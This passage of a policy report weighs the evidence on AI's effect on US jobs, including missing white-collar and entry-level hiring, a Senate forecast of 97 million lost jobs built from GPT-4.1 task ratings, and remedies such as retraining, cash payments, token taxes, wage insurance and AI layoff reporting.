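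These results rule out a collapse, but they are compatible with the Stanford findings. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 3 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall among them would equal about 0.6 percent of total employment, which a national measure could easily miss.

### The missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The report comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training for workers affected by AI and so has some stake in the finding.

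Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Like the Stanford researchers, they attribute the gap to people companies never hired. They also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while elsewhere it barely changed.

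Unlike the 700,000, which is a count, the 1.5 million depends on the trend one picks. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, found twice as many missing jobs using a somewhat different group of industries and their 2015 to 2019 trend, which was growth of 1.9 percent a year. Assuming growth of 1.4 percent would have lowered his total by about 1.3 million. The labour force has also been shrinking, so some of the workers the trend assumes may not exist. The contrast between white-collar work and the rest of the economy is better evidence than either total.

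### What has changed since 2013

In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers in the near future. The Burning Glass Institute now expects generative AI to affect high-skilled professional work most. Young graduates are therefore heavily exposed. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, 63 percent of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 were in professional, management, business or financial occupations in 2026, compared with 17 percent of people that age without a degree. Governments also have better tools for measuring exposure to AI, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

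Exposure still isn't the same as job loss. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. That range is much more usable than the one in McKinsey's 2017 forecast. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, mostly in offices, shops and transport. So professionals may see the largest changes in their work while clerks and shop assistants lose the most jobs.

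The most important change for policy is that the losses so far are mainly jobs that young people did not get. The White House staff of 2016 were thinking of a driver or machinist who had lost a job, and most of their remedies begin after a layoff.

### The forecast of 97 million lost jobs

The largest recent forecast is that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs, roughly six in ten, in ten years. It comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee wrote at the request of Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior Democratic-aligned member.

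Like Frey and Osborne, the Senate staff started from O\*NET. They took 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations, about 20 each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort each task into one of four classes: machines could not do it within ten years, could do it with a person involved, could partly do it, or could fully do it. They then averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice, converted the average into a percentage of workers displaced, and multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023.

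The two methods produce very different pictures of the same jobs.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, Frey and Osborne (2013) | Share of jobs replaced in ten years, Senate staff (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98 percent | 76 percent |
| Cashiers | 97 percent | 59 percent |
| Accountants and auditors | 94 percent | 64 percent |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79 percent | 47 percent |
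| Personal care aides | 74 percent | 25 percent |
| Software developers | 4 to 13 percent | 54 percent |
| Registered nurses | 1 percent | 40 percent |

The first column is the probability that machines could do the whole job, while the second is the share of jobs lost. The 2013 formula pushed scores towards 0 and 100, whereas an average of 20 ratings tends towards the middle because nearly every job has some tasks a machine could do and some it couldn't.

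The newer method is better because it rates tasks, as the OECD critics of the 2013 study wanted, and because its forecast has a date, so anyone can check it in 2035.

In other ways, the Senate staff's estimate is worse than Frey and Osborne's. Frey and Osborne tested whether their classifier could reproduce labels it had not seen, while the Senate staff describe no comparison with human raters or with what happened to jobs in the past. The staff also don't give the percentages they used to convert "partly" into a number of workers, though the total depends directly on them. GPT-4.1 was almost certainly trained on the 2013 study and many articles about it, so its ratings are not independent of that study.

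The last step, from the share of work machines could do to the number of jobs lost, is the weakest, and Frey and Osborne declined to take it. The Senate staff's multiplication leaves out wages, regulation and demand. If machines take over 54 percent of developers' work, companies need 54 percent fewer developers only if they want no more software than before. If they want about 2.2 times as much, they need as many developers as before.

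If output stayed the same, replacing six in ten workers over ten years would mean growth in output per hour of about 9 percent a year, and the latest figure is 2.1 percent. The forecasts for some occupations also look doubtful. Cashier jobs are predicted to disappear about five times as fast as they did between 2016 and 2024. Home health and personal care aides are predicted to lose a combined 2.5 million jobs, although the 2013 scores were already badly wrong about personal care aides.

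Even if the forecast is right, losing 97 million jobs in ten years means losing about 6 percent a year, a share that American businesses normally destroy and replace every three months. The Senate staff's most important claim is that this time AI could take the new jobs too, so that a factory worker who learns to code would find a machine doing the coding. ChatGPT's ratings of existing tasks provide no evidence for that claim.

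The staff admit that nobody knows what will happen and call the result "one potential future", but, as in 2013, people repeat the number more often than the caveat.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a forecast in May 2025 that will be easier to grade. He said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed without such a rise, and the five-year mark is May 2030. Jassem (2026) reports in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* that Anthropic has since described three levels of disruption instead of one.

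### Retraining and AI literacy

Training is again the remedy almost everyone supports. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 told the Labor Department to promote AI skills and pay for rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI. RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded in June 2026, has more than $500 million to spend (Boak, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026). It will start in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its backers include about two dozen companies and philanthropies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (The Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026).

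RAISE US's plan to work closely with employers follows the best evidence from the older programmes. But at Per Scholas's cost of about $8,000 per person, $500 million would train only about 62,500 people, or about one in 180 of the workers who McKinsey thinks may have to change occupation. RAISE US could do more good by running randomized trials in its four states, because existing trials predate AI agents.

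The earlier finding that certificates are valuable also still applies. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential, and that only about one in seven workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining.

The choice of occupation does not carry over, because AI now does much of the computer support work that Per Scholas taught. The trainees will often be different too. Someone who can't get a first job needs experience more than new skills, so the closest predecessor is Year Up, which included six-month internships. Internships are hard to supply in large numbers. *Breaking the Bottleneck* (Leiden, Kiernan and Artze-Vega, 2026) found that demand for work-based learning in Colorado already far exceeds supply, and the state wants every high school graduate to finish a work placement, a credential or 12 college credits by 2029. If AI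 also removes the simple tasks that companies used to give interns, placements will become scarcer.

AI literacy programmes have followed the campaign to teach everyone to code. Ramírez and colleagues report that employers' demand for "AI fluency" has grown elevenfold since 2022, a claim similar to the old counts of unfilled programming jobs. Programmers stayed scarce for about eight years after the advice to learn coding became popular. Knowing how to use a particular AI tool will probably lose its value faster, since the tools change every few months and are getting easier to use. Workers who trained for jobs that use AI heavily also gained less than those who chose general courses, at least up to 2023.

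Companies also run their own training programmes. According to a newsletter from Kelly Education, Amazon has committed $2.5 billion to one and has helped more than 300,000 employees earn degrees or certificates over 14 years. As with Singapore's training credits, there is no comparison group, so nobody can tell how the courses affected employees' pay.

### Guaranteed income

AI executives still talk about universal cash payments, but legislators have proposed little more than another pilot. A bill that Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman introduced in 2025 would pay 10,000 people about the local rent for a two-bedroom home each month for three years, with another 10,000 as a comparison group.

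With 20,000 people, the pilot would have a margin of error on employment of about 1 point either way, compared with about 3 points in Illinois and Texas. That would settle whether cash slightly reduces work among people on low incomes. But this pilot, like the earlier ones, would not test what cash does when jobs run out.

The older results also come from low-income participants, so they are a poor guide to how payments would help professionals who lose office jobs. The $1,000 a month that participants received in Illinois and Texas would replace only 13 percent of the pay from a $90,000 job. It would hardly help with a mortgage, and a payment large enough to help would cost several times as much.

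The cash trial is more relevant to young adults who can't find a first job, because it enrolled people aged 21 to 40. Its participants did not find better jobs, so cash seems unlikely to make up for the loss of entry-level hiring.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, thinks cash is the wrong priority. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes spending some of the gains from AI on jobs in care, education and public services, so that employers have to compete for workers. The White House staff of 2016 took the same view, though low unemployment supported their case at the time.

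### Taxes on robots and tokens

The Senate staff want a robot tax on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. They don't define a robot in their summary, so the old problem of deciding which machines count remains. Because only large corporations would pay, one could avoid the tax by buying the same work from a small supplier that owns the robots.

A newer idea is to tax the tokens that AI models process. Amodei suggested in 2025 that perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue could go to the government, and Anthropic's policy proposals of October 2025 included taxes on computing power or tokens if job losses became serious. Tokens are easier to count than robots, since AI companies already bill for them. But companies can run free models on their own computers without being billed for tokens, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

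A small token tax would raise money without protecting many jobs. Suppose a company can pay $10,000 a year for AI that does the work of a $50,000 employee. A 3 percent tax adds $300, which won't change the company's decision. The tax would have to exceed 400 percent to make the employee cheaper, and at that rate hardly anyone would use AI. At 3 percent, every $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion, or about $11 per American adult.

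Acemoglu and colleagues' distinction between machines that replace people and machines that help them also matters for AI. The Stanford study found that young people's employment fell where AI did the work but not where it helped. A token tax can't separate these uses, because a lawyer who drafts faster with AI and a law firm that stops hiring assistants may buy the same tokens.

The Korean results apply only loosely to AI. A robot is a single large purchase that managers can postpone, whereas companies pay for AI as they use it and the price keeps falling, so a modest tax might delay adoption by only a few months.

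Norway's experience with payroll taxes seems more useful, because it suggests that governments should make hiring cheaper before companies reorganise around AI. Sweden did something similar from 2007, when it cut payroll taxes for workers under about 26 by roughly half. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. The Swedish cut is probably the best precedent for the tax changes RAISE US is exploring to encourage companies to keep people in work.

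### Wage insurance and unemployment benefits

Wage insurance has returned as a proposal for workers who change careers. Anthropic also proposed reviving Trade Adjustment Assistance, which once included wage insurance, in a version for people displaced by AI.

The American evidence should carry over to older office workers who lose their jobs. An experienced accountant who has to take a worse-paid job is in much the same position as the factory workers over 50 who went back to work sooner with wage insurance. The lessons about deadlines and paperwork also apply, and employers might still lower their offers under a national scheme.

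However, limiting help to people displaced by AI would be a mistake. Under the trade programme, some investigators were much stricter than others about what had caused a layoff, even though imports leave customs records. If a company bought AI software and lost a contract in the same month, nobody could say reliably whether it cut ten jobs because of the software. Insurance for all displaced workers, as the White House proposed in 2016, would not require anyone to determine the cause.

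Wage insurance and unemployment benefits do little for people looking for their first job, who have no lost wage to insure and usually can't claim benefits because those depend on past earnings. If AI continues to reduce hiring more than it causes layoffs, even a generous version of the 2016 reforms would miss many of the people AI affects.

Proposals to extend benefits automatically in downturns have a related problem. A rule that extended benefits only when the unemployment rate rose would have done nothing in November 2026, when employers cut jobs but the rate fell. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work would be a better trigger.

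The case for repairing unemployment insurance doesn't depend on any AI forecast. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The White House's safety-net proposals held up better than its forecasts about drivers because they didn't depend on a forecast either.

### Proposals without a predecessor

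Several current ideas were not among the eight older cases, so they have no earlier grades for comparison. One is the Senate staff's proposal for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. For someone who works 40 hours for $1,000, this raises the hourly cost from $25 to $31.25, so output per hour has to rise by a quarter or the employer loses money. Most trials of a four-day week involve companies that volunteered, presumably because they expected it to suit them. A useful test would randomly assign willing companies to a four-day week or their usual schedule, and include hospitals and shops, where staff can't easily fit five days' work into four.

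The staff also want workers to elect at least 45 percent of large companies' directors, partly so that they can influence how companies use AI. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that ended mandatory worker directors for some new companies. Those with worker directors did not pay higher wages, and they invested more in machinery and other capital. Worker directors may be valuable for other reasons, but these results do not suggest that they would slow automation.

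The staff also proposed requiring large companies to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock. This would benefit people who already work at profitable companies, but not the people those companies stop hiring.

Through a public wealth fund, the government would own shares in AI companies or in business generally and pay every citizen from the returns. Anthropic listed such funds among its ideas for a severe shock, and OpenAI proposed one in April 2026. Paying every American adult $1,000 a year would cost about $270 billion. At a 4 percent return, that would require a fund of nearly $7 trillion, more than three times the size of Norway's.

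Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by about 1.8 percentage points. So there is decent evidence on how small permanent payments affect work, but much less on how a government should acquire shares in AI companies. If investors already expect AI to be hugely profitable, a fund that buys shares at market prices pays for those profits in advance. To share in the gains more cheaply, the government would have to take the shares as a tax, and nobody knows how much that would discourage investment.

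Sperling's public jobs have a small precedent in Austria. From 2020, the town of Gramatneusiedl guaranteed work to long-term unemployed residents. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that long-term unemployment there almost disappeared and that participants were better off and happier. Results from one town can't show what would happen if the government hired millions of former office workers, many of whom may not want care work.

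The cheapest proposal is to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to send the Labor Department quarterly figures, including positions they left unfilled because of AI. Since March 2025, New York State's form for announcing mass layoffs has had a simpler version of this requirement, a box to tick if automation was a reason. No company ticked it for most of the first year.

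Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job losses. One that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI made them unnecessary, and one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy. Many managers won't know whether AI was the cause, particularly for people they never hired. Before Congress relied on such reports, researchers would need to compare them with payroll records and check whether the companies that blame AI use more of it. Meng and Chen want records of recruitment, replacement and departures, linked to each employer's use of AI before those decisions. Large companies already have most of this information, and collecting it would not require anyone to explain why a job disappeared.
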